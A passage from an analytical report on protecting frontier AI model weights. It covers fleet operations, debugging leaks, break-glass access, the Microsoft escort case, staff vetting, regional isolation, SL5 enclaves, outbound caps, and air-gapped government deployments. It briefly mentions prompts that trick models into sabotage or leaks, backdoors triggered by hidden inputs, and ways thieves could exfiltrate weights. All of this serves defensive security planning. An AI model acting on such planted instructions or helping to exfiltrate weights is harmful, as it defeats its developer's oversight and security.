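A global fleet has users at every hour, so repairs to a failing service cannot wait until approvers are at work, as a release that needs eleven approvals usually can. Someone must be able to repair the service at three in the morning, and the people and tools involved are additional routes to the weights.

### Who keeps the fleet running

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 hosts with eight accelerators each, and an accelerator develops a serious fault once in ten years on average. The fleet then has about 8,000 faults a year, or 22 a day. When a whole region fails, its traffic moves to other regions and may overload them. A bad software release can affect thousands of hosts at once. Staff have limited time to fix some failures. For example, with a one-hour key lease, hosts may start losing permission to use the weights 30 minutes after the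 KMS fails.

Four groups usually deal with these problems, although companies divide the work differently.

| Role | Typical work | What they can often reach |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer at the developer | Diagnosing faults in the serving software, restoring earlier releases | Logs, deployment tools and sometimes a command line on a host |
| Cloud operator's engineer | Repairing the hypervisor, network and storage | The control plane and, unless a TEE or similar barrier prevents it, host memory |
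| Chip maker's support engineer | Explaining faults in accelerators and drivers | Reports and memory dumps from customers, returned parts, sometimes a shared screen |
| Technician on site | Replacing accelerators, drives and cables | The hardware itself, including running servers |

An on-call engineer can be away from their desk but must respond to an alert within minutes. They therefore need a way to reach the fleet from home, which gives an attacker another laptop and another network to target.

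### Night shifts or several countries

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people, or about five after allowing for leave and illness. If two people must be on duty so that one can approve the other's access, the team needs about ten.

The alternative is to hand the work from country to country as the day moves, which engineers call "follow the sun". Teams in California, Ireland and Singapore could each cover eight hours during their own daytime. Each team would need four people to fill two posts for 56 hours a week, so the developer would need twelve in total.

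| | Night shifts in one country | Daytime shifts in three countries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 12 |
| Jurisdictions | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that someone steals the weights or lets a thief in, at 0.1% per person per year | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Handovers between countries per day | 0 | 3 |

If operations staff are spread across three countries instead of one, three governments can put legal or personal pressure on someone with access, which matters far more than having two extra people. The developer also has to vet staff under three sets of employment and privacy laws. With a single country, however, some staff have to work at night, when they are more likely to make mistakes or approve a request without reading it properly, and have fewer colleagues around to notice something odd.

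A developer can get most of the benefit of both arrangements by separating ordinary repairs from access to hosts. Teams in all three countries would make ordinary repairs with tools that cannot read the weights. Only staff in the home country could open a session on a host, so the daytime team abroad would wake one of them when it needed a session.

These figures cover a single team. If the developer and three cloud operators each employ twelve people in this way, the total is 48. Ten regions with two technicians on duty at all times would add 100 more, and those technicians cannot hand over to colleagues in another country because they have to be in the building. RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to be able to copy the weights, so a fleet with 148 operations staff can meet that limit only if its design keeps most of them from accessing the weights in plaintext.

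### An incident minute by minute

The timeline below describes an invented but ordinary incident. At three in the morning, hosts in one region start to crash.

| Minute | What happens | Where plaintext weights could leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The serving program crashes on 40 hosts, and monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer | Crash reports that include the program's memory |
| 6 | The engineer reads the logs and restores the previous release, but the crashes continue | Detailed logs that record values from tensors |
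| 15 | The engineer asks for two hours' access to one host, and a colleague approves | Access to more hosts than the job requires |
| 20 | The engineer attaches a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show its memory | The debugger and any files saved from it |
| 45 | The engineer reproduces the crash on a test host | Another copy of the weights, perhaps under weaker controls |
| 60 | The chip maker's support engineer asks for a dump of one accelerator's memory | A file of up to 80 GB from an H100, sent to another company |
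| 80 | The support engineer traces the fault to a firmware update, and the cloud operator reverses it | The operator's own administrative tools |
| 120 | The service is stable, and the engineer ends the session | Dumps and test copies that nobody deletes |
| Next day | The team reviews the session and the cause of the fault | Dumps attached to the incident report |

Everyone in this incident acts reasonably, but their work could still leave parts of the model in several new places. The two-hour limit on access doesn't remove those parts. The review should therefore explain the crash and account for every file that staff created during the incident.

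### Leaks through debugging

A memory dump is a copy of everything in a program's or machine's memory at one moment. A dump of a host's main memory contains the whole model if the loading software has left a copy there, as H Company's originally did. Dumps from all the accelerators in a replica together also contain the whole model. Many systems automatically send crash reports to a central service, so a large outgoing file may look normal to the security team.

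Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory dumps among the features someone could use to bypass an accelerator's protected boundary. A TEE should stop the host's administrator from making a useful dump, but a program inside the TEE is trusted, so it can still write its own crash report to an ordinary disk. The developer has to remove this feature before approving the software's measurement.

For most crashes, engineers need only a list of the functions that were running, error codes and hardware readings, which take up far less space than a full memory dump. If the system rejects reports larger than 10 megabytes, a thief would need at least 100,000 of them to steal a 1 TB model, which should be easy to notice. When engineers do need a full dump, the host can encrypt it with a key that only a few people can use, keep it in the same region and delete it after a week.

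Staff often don't need copies of the weights for testing either, since a test model with random weights, like the one for AI agents, will reproduce many crashes. The developer can also send crash dumps from the test model to a chip maker without revealing anything about the real weights.

### Designs that reduce human access

Software can handle the most common fault, a broken host, without anyone logging in. It stops sending requests to the host, restarts it and tests it. If the host fails again, the software takes it out of service and adds it to a repair list. With 22 faulty hosts a day and three days for each repair, 66 hosts would be out of service at any time, so spare capacity of about 0.7% would cover them. Technicians could do most repairs during the day.

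Automatic removal needs a limit, since a faulty test could take thousands of healthy hosts out of service. For example, the software could be limited to removing 2% of a region's hosts in an hour and alert a person if it reaches that limit.

For problems that need a person's judgment, the developer can give engineers a fixed menu of remote actions instead of a command line. An engineer could restart a host, move traffic to another region, restore an approved release, or collect a size-limited report. Each action would accept only a few kinds of input, such as a host name. Someone who misused the menu could interrupt the service but could not read the weights. Adding an action that runs any script the engineer supplies would remove this protection.

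A cloud company can apply the same principle to its own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that it avoid installing its control programs inside customers' virtual machines and restrict its operators' use of the control plane.

If automatic removal handled 95% of the 8,000 yearly faults and the menu handled another 4%, engineers would need to open a session on a host about 80 times a year. A reviewer could then practically check a full recording of the commands and output from every session. Like other logs, the recording should leave the host immediately. It may also need its own protection, because it will contain any weights the engineer displays.

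Break-glass access is emergency permission that bypasses the normal approval steps. Staff use it when, for example, the approval system itself fails.

1. The developer keeps the emergency credentials offline, for example on hardware keys in two safes.
2. Using them alerts the security team immediately and starts a recording.
3. The permission covers one region or system and expires after an hour.
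4. People who did not take part review the recording within a day, and the developer replaces the credentials.

Reviewing emergency access afterward can deter an employee who expects to be caught, but it cannot recover stolen weights. The emergency role should therefore let staff restart or shut down systems, but not export weights or change who may obtain keys. If the KMS fails, staff can use the role to start a backup KMS that still checks every host's attestation. An attacker might cause an outage to make staff use the emergency role, so an unexplained failure just before its use deserves investigation. Frequent use is also a problem, because reviewers soon treat the alerts as routine.

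### AWS's claim of no operator access

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its Nitro System, which its Trainium servers use, as designed for "zero operator access" to customers' data. According to AWS, even its most privileged operators can use only authenticated, audited administrative interfaces that cannot reach customers' workloads. In effect, these interfaces limit AWS's own staff to a fixed set of actions.

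AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine the claim in the last quarter of 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review of Nitro's design, focused on specific claims about its interfaces. AWS lists several statements that the review supported.

- AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to the underlying host.
- No administrative interface can access customer content on that host.
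- Employees have no mechanism for accessing customer content on the host's own storage or on encrypted network disks.

NCC Group found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims "as a matter of design", which is better evidence than the company's word alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS also includes the guarantee in its service terms, and that outsiders usually struggle to verify such restrictions.

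A 2022 design review can't show that every production host follows the design, and it doesn't cover later changes. The listed claims concern logins, interfaces and storage, not what a technician with tools could do to a running server. They also don't limit the customer's staff, so a developer's engineer with a command line inside the virtual machine can still read the weights there. When Amazon runs a model under its own name through Bedrock, a developer also has to ask which Amazon employees manage the Bedrock software, since excluding operators from the host doesn't determine who manages that software.

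### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft met this rule by using "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered commands on the foreign engineers' behalf. The arrangement had existed for nearly a decade and covered highly sensitive data below the classified level.

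An engineer in China would take a support request and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer described the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of interactions with China-based staff each month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as preferred.

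Many escorts could not judge what they were entering. One told ProPublica that "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work was malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something harmful, but he thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Federal guidance on maintenance by uncleared staff already called for technically qualified escorts.

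Cost helps explain the use of escorts. Indy Crowley, who presented the idea to the government for Microsoft, said defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to do the work directly. He considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer systems or data, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests. It also cited monitoring and automated code reviews, and said it had disclosed the escort model to the government. But ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China.

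The official response developed over several months.

- In July 2025, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, as ProPublica reported.
- In August, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation. Despite Hegseth's statement, the department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might still be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country.
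- In September, new rules limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries". According to ProPublica, they also required technically qualified escorts and logs that identify both people and record the commands.
- In December, President Trump signed a law that bars anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems, ProPublica reported.

Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer attacked a government system. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The case did not involve model weights, but the same arrangement could expose them. If an escort pasted an unfamiliar script into a serving host, the script could read the weights as easily as the escort's own commands could. A fixed menu would protect the weights better, because it limits what even a deceived employee can do.

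The case also shows how hard it is to know who maintains a rented system. The Defense Department's own technology agency at first struggled to find anyone who had heard of the escorts. ProPublica found a similar arrangement in a Microsoft cloud for other federal agencies. A developer that rents hosts should ask the operator which countries its support staff and subcontractors work from, and who writes the commands those workers run.

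### Vetting the people who remain

Some staff will still need access to the weights or to the machines that hold them. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning these staff to five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with checks and obligations that increase with the level. Staff at every level complete a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance questionnaire.

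| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background checks, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Notice of travel, acknowledgment of two-person approval |
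| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | The same interviews, intensive monitoring on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people who move to a more sensitive job or whose behavior raises concern. New staff may get provisional access before their vetting is complete, but only with additional controls.

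These levels also determine who can enter a Red Zone, the draft's term for a physically protected area with access to the SL5 network. Only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times, and the site must log what they do. By the same calculation as for the on-call team, a site that needs two custodians on duty around the clock has to employ about ten, so ten such sites would need about 100. The draft's escort rule doesn't require technical skill, which Microsoft's escorts often lacked.

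Thiergart and colleagues wrote these rules for networks that develop models and run them internally, so a public serving fleet would be a much larger undertaking. They doubt that private vetting is enough even for those internal networks, calling it "inherently limited" because a company can use only the sources legally open to private employers. One open question in the draft is whether developers will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

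*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that government agencies sponsor formal clearances for some staff and give companies intelligence about insider threats. It also proposes that companies employ security officers who know how to assess clearances, and says companies could build their own clearance-like systems outside classified programs.

Government vetting has limits too. Microsoft's escorts had clearances, but these were little evidence that they could recognize a malicious command. Vetting files are also valuable to someone trying to recruit insiders, since they describe people's finances, families and foreign contacts. Around the time Microsoft was developing its escort system, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances. A developer that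 collects similar files on its weight custodians would have to protect those files almost as carefully as the weights.

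## Isolating regions and sites from one another

Any host, key service or employee can be compromised despite the controls described so far. The damage depends on how much the compromised part shares with the rest of the fleet. If regions share accounts or administrative systems, an intruder who enters the least secure site may be able to reach all the others.

### Separating ordinary regions

To isolate a region, a developer gives it its own cloud account, logins, key service and control plane. A stolen administrator password for a region in Germany then won't work in a Japanese region. Hosts in different regions rarely need to communicate, so the operator can also block network traffic between regions.

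Isolation, like regional keys, protects the models that a compromised region doesn't serve, but it doesn't make the theft of a model the region does serve any less serious. Suppose a developer has ten regions, each with a 1% yearly risk of compromise, and serves its newest model from only three of them. If an intruder can move freely between regions, a break-in at any of the ten can lead to the newest model, and the chance of losing it is 9.6% a year. With full isolation, only a break-in at one of the three regions that serve the model can expose it, and the chance is 3.0%.

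Isolation also limits the reach of tampering. An intruder who alters the serving software in one of ten equally busy regions affects about a tenth of users. The developer can compare that region's answers with those from the other nine and rebuild the region from clean copies.

No region is fully independent, because each needs weights and software from a central source. If regions log in to the central store to fetch files, the store should let each one read only the models assigned to it. If the store sends the files out instead, regions don't need a login, but the store needs permission to write to every region. Either way, an intruder who takes control of the central system may be able to take every model. If the central system has a 1% yearly risk of being compromised, the chance of losing the newest model rises from 3.0% to 3.9%.

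Other shared services can undo the separation too.

| Shared service | What an intruder could do in every region | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | Log in as an administrator | A separate signing key for each region |
| Release system | Install altered serving software | Releases to one region at a time |
| Key policy | Let their own program decrypt the weights | Separate key services and administrators |
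| Model store | Download or replace weights | Read-only access to assigned models, signed manifests |
| Monitoring system | Run commands through its software on each host | Monitoring software that sends data but accepts no commands |

The Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook service, described earlier, shows how a shared login system defeats isolation. The attackers used a single signing key to open accounts at dozens of separate organizations without breaking into each one. Regional cloud accounts have the same weakness if they all accept tokens signed with one key.

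A developer can look for shared services by disconnecting one region from the others, and from all central systems, for an hour at a quiet time. If the region's hosts can't restart, get keys or let staff log in, something they need is outside the region. This test won't reveal an unused administrator account that works in every region, so the developer also has to compare the permissions in each region.

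Releasing software to one region at a time gives staff a chance to stop a bad version before it reaches every region. With ten regions and a two-hour wait after each, the last region gets the new version after 18 hours. The wait helps limit outages and altered answers, but it does little against a version that sends out the weights, because that version only has to run in the first region.

Separate accounts don't protect nearby sites from the same physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The attacks caused regional outages. During an outage, operators may be tempted to load a model wherever they have spare machines. The developer should decide in advance which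 regions may receive each model, so that its newest weights don't end up in a less secure place.

### The SL5 network

Ordinary regional isolation still leaves complete models on machines with a path to the internet. Two designs from 2026 go much further because they are meant to withstand an attacker with the resources of a leading state.

The first is the draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.), published by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose participants include engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data center companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft is an overlay, a list of additions and changes to an existing catalog of US government security controls. Later versions will build on the Defense Department's rules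 for cloud systems with secret data, which the next section covers.

The draft's main use case is a developer whose models can nearly automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers, so they design for researchers who need to keep changing their code.

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. It can include several data centers and offices, and researchers and AI agents can run experiments there. The inner layer consists of the Weight Enclaves, which contain the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including training and inference systems. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly over a network.

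Links between facilities in the outer layer must pass through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The second encrypts the output of the first, so if an attacker finds a flaw in one product, the other still protects the data. If each product had an independent 1% chance of a flaw that the attacker knew about, the chance for both would be 0.01%. The real benefit may be smaller, because two suppliers can use the same chip or software library.

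Traffic that leaves an enclave's protected area must also travel through a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms. US rules for classified facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. The protected area must have shielding against radio leaks, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them.

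### Moving weights by courier

An enclave may send only a limited amount of data over its network connection, so a complete model has to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who takes ten hours to deliver a 1 TB drive averages about 220 Mbit/s, roughly 450 times slower than the 100 Gbit/s links in the earlier example. That is tolerable for a finished model, since a developer with ten enclaves and one new version a month would need nine deliveries per release.

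Each drive holds another complete copy of the model, so the developer should record it in the inventory and send its key by a different route. The receiving site should erase or destroy the drive after loading the weights.

Training one model at several sites is much harder, because the sites normally have to exchange large updates throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make this infeasible. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its attempts, they suggest a speculative alternative in which each site would train separately and couriers would carry the updates between sites once a day.

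Keeping each enclave in a single facility also makes the enclave easier to attack physically. Help Net Security notes that large AI data centers have fixed, known locations and need huge supplies of power and water. A developer with only one enclave would have nowhere to run the model if an attacker disabled that site. A second enclave could take over, but only if a courier had already delivered the current weights.

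### Capping outbound data

The limit on outbound data is meant to prevent the theft of a whole model even if nobody notices the intruder. Hardware at the enclave's boundary enforces a maximum rate that the enclave's own software cannot raise. If the weights take up S bits and the maximum rate is r bits per second, extracting them takes at least S/r seconds.

The table applies this to a 1 TB model, with four kilobytes for a thousand-token answer as before.

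| Shortest time to take out 1 TB | Outbound cap | Thousand-token answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93 Mbit/s | 250 million |
| 30 days | 3.1 Mbit/s | 8.3 million |
| 1 year | 254 kbit/s | 685,000 |
| 2 years | 127 kbit/s | 342,000 |

These caps are illustrative, and Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose one that suits its model's size and the threats it faces. A cap low enough that stealing the whole model would take two years would allow 2,000 employees about 170 long answers each per day. A public service that sends 1 TB of text a day, the amount Rinberg and colleagues assumed, would need a cap about 730 times higher, and an intruder could then take the whole model in a day.

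Running the same model in several enclaves weakens the cap. Suppose the cap is set so that stealing the weights from one enclave would take two years. An intruder who controls ten enclaves and takes a different tenth of the weights from each would need only 73 days, or about 37 if they copied only four bits of each one-byte weight. The developer should therefore set a total for all the enclaves and divide it among them.

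Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to get more use out of a small cap on outbound data. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can remove it. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the outbound data by 90%. Systems that need a lot of the model's output can run inside the enclave and send out only a summary. A highly capable model could also write a short plan for an experiment for a weaker model in the outer network to carry out.

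The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output users need. If the cap is set so that stealing a 1 TB model takes two years, an intruder could take a 16 GB model such as Llama-3-8B in about 12 days. Research secrets are even smaller. In a talk on data center security, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) called them much harder to protect than weights because a secret may be only a few lines of code.

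### What the accelerators must do

The draft treats each accelerator in an enclave as separate from its host and assumes that an intruder may control the host completely. The accelerator receives encrypted data and blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. It encrypts the results before allowing the host to read that memory again.

This requires features that current chips provide only in part.

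| Requirement | Attack it addresses | Gap in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs or similar products |
|---|---|---|
| An identity key built into the chip, which the host cannot read | A fake accelerator that requests the weights | A forged CPU attestation can undermine checks on the GPU |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | An intruder with full control of the host | The isolation depends on the CPU's TEE |
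| Encryption of all data between accelerators | A tap on a cable or circuit board | Blackwell encrypts links among up to eight GPUs; other network traffic needs separate encryption |
| Refusal to run any unsigned code | A program that copies out the weights | Code checks also depend on the CPU's TEE |
| Tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext | Probes attached to the chip or its memory | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |

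Signed code alone cannot stop the composition attacks described earlier, in which an intruder combines approved programs to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two solutions. The accelerator's firmware could check that programs run in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, developers could combine many calculations into one program, called a fused kernel, and check that it cannot leak weights. Fused kernels don't require the chip maker's help, but they may complicate the developer's software.

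Chip makers take years to add hardware security features, so developers have to ask for them early. The draft also calls for tests on a sample of accelerators before a developer accepts a delivery. Testers would check, for example, that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Sampling should reveal a feature that fails on every chip, but it could easily miss a few altered chips. If one chip in 1,000 had a hidden flaw, a sample of 100 would have only a 9.5% chance of including a flawed chip. The draft therefore adds physical inspections, checks on suppliers and protection against tampering during manufacturing.

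### Open questions and public serving

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryptors. They also leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Incoming data is another open problem. A prompt or training file may contain instructions that trick a model into sabotaging research or leaking secrets. The draft requires all outside data to wait in a separate staging area until automated screening approves it. People review the data that the software flags, or at least a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best current screening fails against sophisticated attackers.

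The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible part, so the draft covers a developer's internal use of its models but not serving them to the public. A public connection would break the air gap, require a much higher outbound cap, and overwhelm the screening. If a public service received 250 million prompts a day and the software flagged 0.1% of them, people would have to review 250,000 prompts a day, or a sample of them.

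Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, asked in her 2025 talk whether inference could continue at SL5. According to the draft, it can for internal users. A developer that also offered the same model to the public would need another copy outside the SL5 Network, and an attacker could steal that copy instead. The developer could avoid this by keeping its most capable model internal and selling access only to less capable ones, but it would lose the income from selling access to its best model.

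### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a second, narrower design, in which purpose-built SL5 facilities run trained models. The facilities would rely on partitioning, data diodes and formal verification to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send and receive.

Partitioning divides the system into parts that have only the data and functions they need. For instance, a part that receives user messages doesn't need access to the weights. An intruder who takes over that part then has to get through another boundary to reach the weights.

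A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It can consist of an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error or wrong setting can make the receiving side send data back through the fiber. The sender also can't get confirmation that a message has arrived, so it has to include extra data for correcting errors or send each message more than once.

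Formal verification mathematically proves that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input even for small messages, since a 100-bit message has about 10³⁰ possible values, and checking a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years. RAND applies formal verification to the protocols that carry data between partitions. The proof doesn't catch errors in the specification itself, so a verified protocol could still leak data if its specification wrongly permits it.

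The steps below are a simplified example of how a request could pass through a facility with these parts. RAND's architecture may divide the work differently.

1. A computer outside the protected area gives the user's question a number and puts it in a fixed format.
2. A diode carries the question inward.
3. A verified component checks the length and format, and discards anything that doesn't follow the rules.
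4. The accelerators, in a separate partition, run the model and produce an answer.
5. Another verified component checks the answer's format and limits how much text can leave.
6. A second diode carries the answer outward, and the outside computer uses the number to return it to the right user.

Two diodes pointing in opposite directions allow communication both ways, so an intruder might still send commands in with questions and take weights out with answers. Separate channels let the operator check and limit each one independently. Step 5 would block a raw weight file but not weights hidden in the wording of normal answers, so such a facility would still need an outbound cap or a verifier like the one Rinberg and colleagues built.

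*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide presentation by Steve Comer of RAND and Young (2026), appears to describe an earlier stage of this work. To design an AI data center that would resist state attackers, Comer and Young started with a generic data center and listed each step in its operation. They then removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary, defined what the remaining parts must and must not do, and repeated the process.

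The resulting facility works more like a factory than an ordinary data center, with custom equipment, fixed software and no networking. Few people work on site, and strict rules limit what anyone can bring in. Users have to tolerate delays and downtime. Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those users may accept a slower or less convenient service if they can trust that nobody has stolen or altered the model. Many of these limits would be acceptable to an analyst who submits documents in the evening and reads the results in the morning, but not to a chat service for millions of people.

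### Comparing the two designs

| | Draft SL5 standard | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Top-priority state operations, including theft, sabotage and recruited insiders | Theft, manipulation and misuse by the most advanced states |
| Main purpose | Internal research, training and inference | Running finished models for selected uses |
| Connectivity | No outside network; encrypted links between facilities, but none directly between enclaves | Limited connectivity through one-way channels |
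| Software changes | Tested and signed code can enter an enclave; the outer network allows experiments | Fixed software |
| Readiness | Partial first draft, for use by 2028 or 2029 | Buildable now, according to RAND; detailed design and prototypes come next |

In practice, the designs differ most in how they handle software updates. The draft lets researchers change their code often, but each approved program could contain a flaw that exposes the weights. Fixed software gives an intruder fewer chances to exploit such a flaw and makes formal verification more practical. However, if staff found a serious flaw in it, they might have to prove the corrected version safe and carry it into the building before using it. A model that needed new serving software would face the same delay.

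RAND's claim that developers can build its facilities today seems to conflict with the draft's list of missing accelerator features. This may be partly because RAND's design relies more on isolating the whole building, while the draft calls for each accelerator to withstand a compromised host and a physical attack. RAND's claim is also about the underlying technologies. RAND still calls for detailed design and prototypes, which suggests that the complete system is untested, so developers can't yet rely on it as they would a working facility.

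### Would developers adopt them?

A commercial developer has reasons not to adopt either design. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, gives two in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. IAPS likewise expects private companies to underinvest in security, since a breach also harms national security and other companies.

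Working conditions are another obstacle. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the AI industry and thinks dividing information as strictly as classified programs do would reduce productivity too much. She also doubts that leading engineers would move to remote data centers. The draft partly addresses these concerns by allowing offices in places such as San Francisco to join the SL5 Network, though they would need the same physical protection as the other sites.

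Thiergart estimated informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for SL3 and estimates that an organization could introduce them in six to 12 months. SL5 adds special buildings and chips, which nobody can buy and install in that time.

The task force wants developers to prepare for SL5 without having to use it immediately, so that they can switch it on within a few months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months, and the draft gives six. Nevo argues that developing the necessary tools would not by itself slow AI progress, because companies could wait to deploy them until a model became important enough to national security.

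Nevo proposes that the US government pay for or lead small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. The pilots could test the technology, train staff and run sensitive work for government customers. Thiergart suggests giving cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach SL4 or SL5.

This answer is more convincing for pilots than for a global service. A government can pay for a few facilities and accept their limits, especially if they do work that ordinary data centers can't. But to prepare for SL5 on a large scale, someone would have to pay for buildings and chips years before they were needed. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. Postponing the decision also has a cost because, as IAPS points out, adding security later is more expensive than building it in from the start, and is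 sometimes impossible.

Nevo would also use the pilot facilities as emergency shelters for models found to be critical only after training. Moving a model there would protect it from later theft, but couldn't recover a copy already stolen from the less secure machines it was trained on.

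## Frontier models on classified and air-gapped government systems

US government agencies already run frontier models on networks with no connection to the internet. The agencies use existing data centers and supercomputers rather than the purpose-built facilities that RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose. These sites keep most attackers away from the weights, but they also keep out most of the developer's engineers, who may need the customer's help to monitor, repair or delete the deployed copy.

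### Impact levels and classified clouds

The US Defense Department gives each cloud system an impact level (IL) based on the most sensitive data it may handle.

| Level | Data the system may handle |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled records |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security data |
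| IL6 | Information classified up to secret |
| IL7 | More highly classified information, generally top secret |

The description of IL6 comes from Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department's published scale ends at IL6, but officials and companies use "IL7" for systems that handle more highly classified data.

These levels describe the customer's data, not the model. An IL6 system must protect secret documents from spies and unauthorized staff, which also makes it harder for outsiders to steal the weights. But the level does not stop the system's authorized administrators from copying a developer's files, so the developer needs encryption or contract terms to guard against that.

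Cloud companies use cleared staff to run separate regions for secret and top-secret data. Users reach these regions through government networks, mainly SIPRNet for secret data and JWICS for top secret. Engineers call these networks air-gapped because they have no direct connection to the internet, but each one links many sites and many people. A model on SIPRNet is therefore much less isolated than one in a Weight Enclave under the draft SL5 standard.

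Secret and top-secret networks are separate, so a developer that serves both needs a copy of the weights on each. If it uses three cloud companies, and each company has two sites at each level, there are 12 copies in storage alone.

### Moving a model across an air gap

A host on a classified network can't download a model from the developer's storage. Agencies use different procedures and don't publish all the details, but a transfer generally requires these steps.

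1. An official reviews the model, its software and the planned hardware, and authorizes the system to operate.
2. The developer converts the weights for the site's chips and packages them with the serving software, drivers and every library they need, because nothing inside can fetch a missing file. It encrypts the package and signs a manifest.
3. A courier takes the drives to the site, and the key travels separately.
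4. Staff scan the drives on an isolated computer and check the files against the manifest, using a public key they already have.
5. Staff copy the files onto the classified system, install the model, and compare its answers to test prompts with the developer's results.
6. The site stores or destroys the drives and records every copy it has made.

Files in some older model formats can run code when a program opens them. A scanner may detect that code, but it can't detect a backdoor in the weights, which is a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. The site therefore has to trust the developer's training process or test the model extensively.

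Once staff connect an ordinary drive to a classified system, they normally have to treat the drive as classified too. The developer usually can't take it back, so the drive's inventory entry has to end with the site's record of destruction.

Reviewing and authorizing a model takes much longer than copying it. At 2 GB per second, staff can read a 1 TB model in about eight minutes, so separate passes to scan, check and copy it would take 25 minutes. But suppose a developer releases a new version every four weeks and the site needs six weeks to approve each one. Even if the reviews overlap, the site is one version behind half the time and two versions behind the other half.

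The same delay applies to security fixes. A site with a six-week review would miss RAND's seven-day target for critical updates by five weeks. Outsiders would find it hard to reach the flaw in the meantime, but an authorized user could still exploit it. The developer can shorten the delay by packaging the serving software and safety filters separately from the weights, so that a small fix doesn't require transferring another terabyte of files and a full review of the model.

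### Three places to run it

| | Classified region of a commercial cloud | Government-owned machine | Appliance on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Amazon's and Microsoft's regions for classified data | The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos | An air-gapped installation of Google Distributed Cloud |
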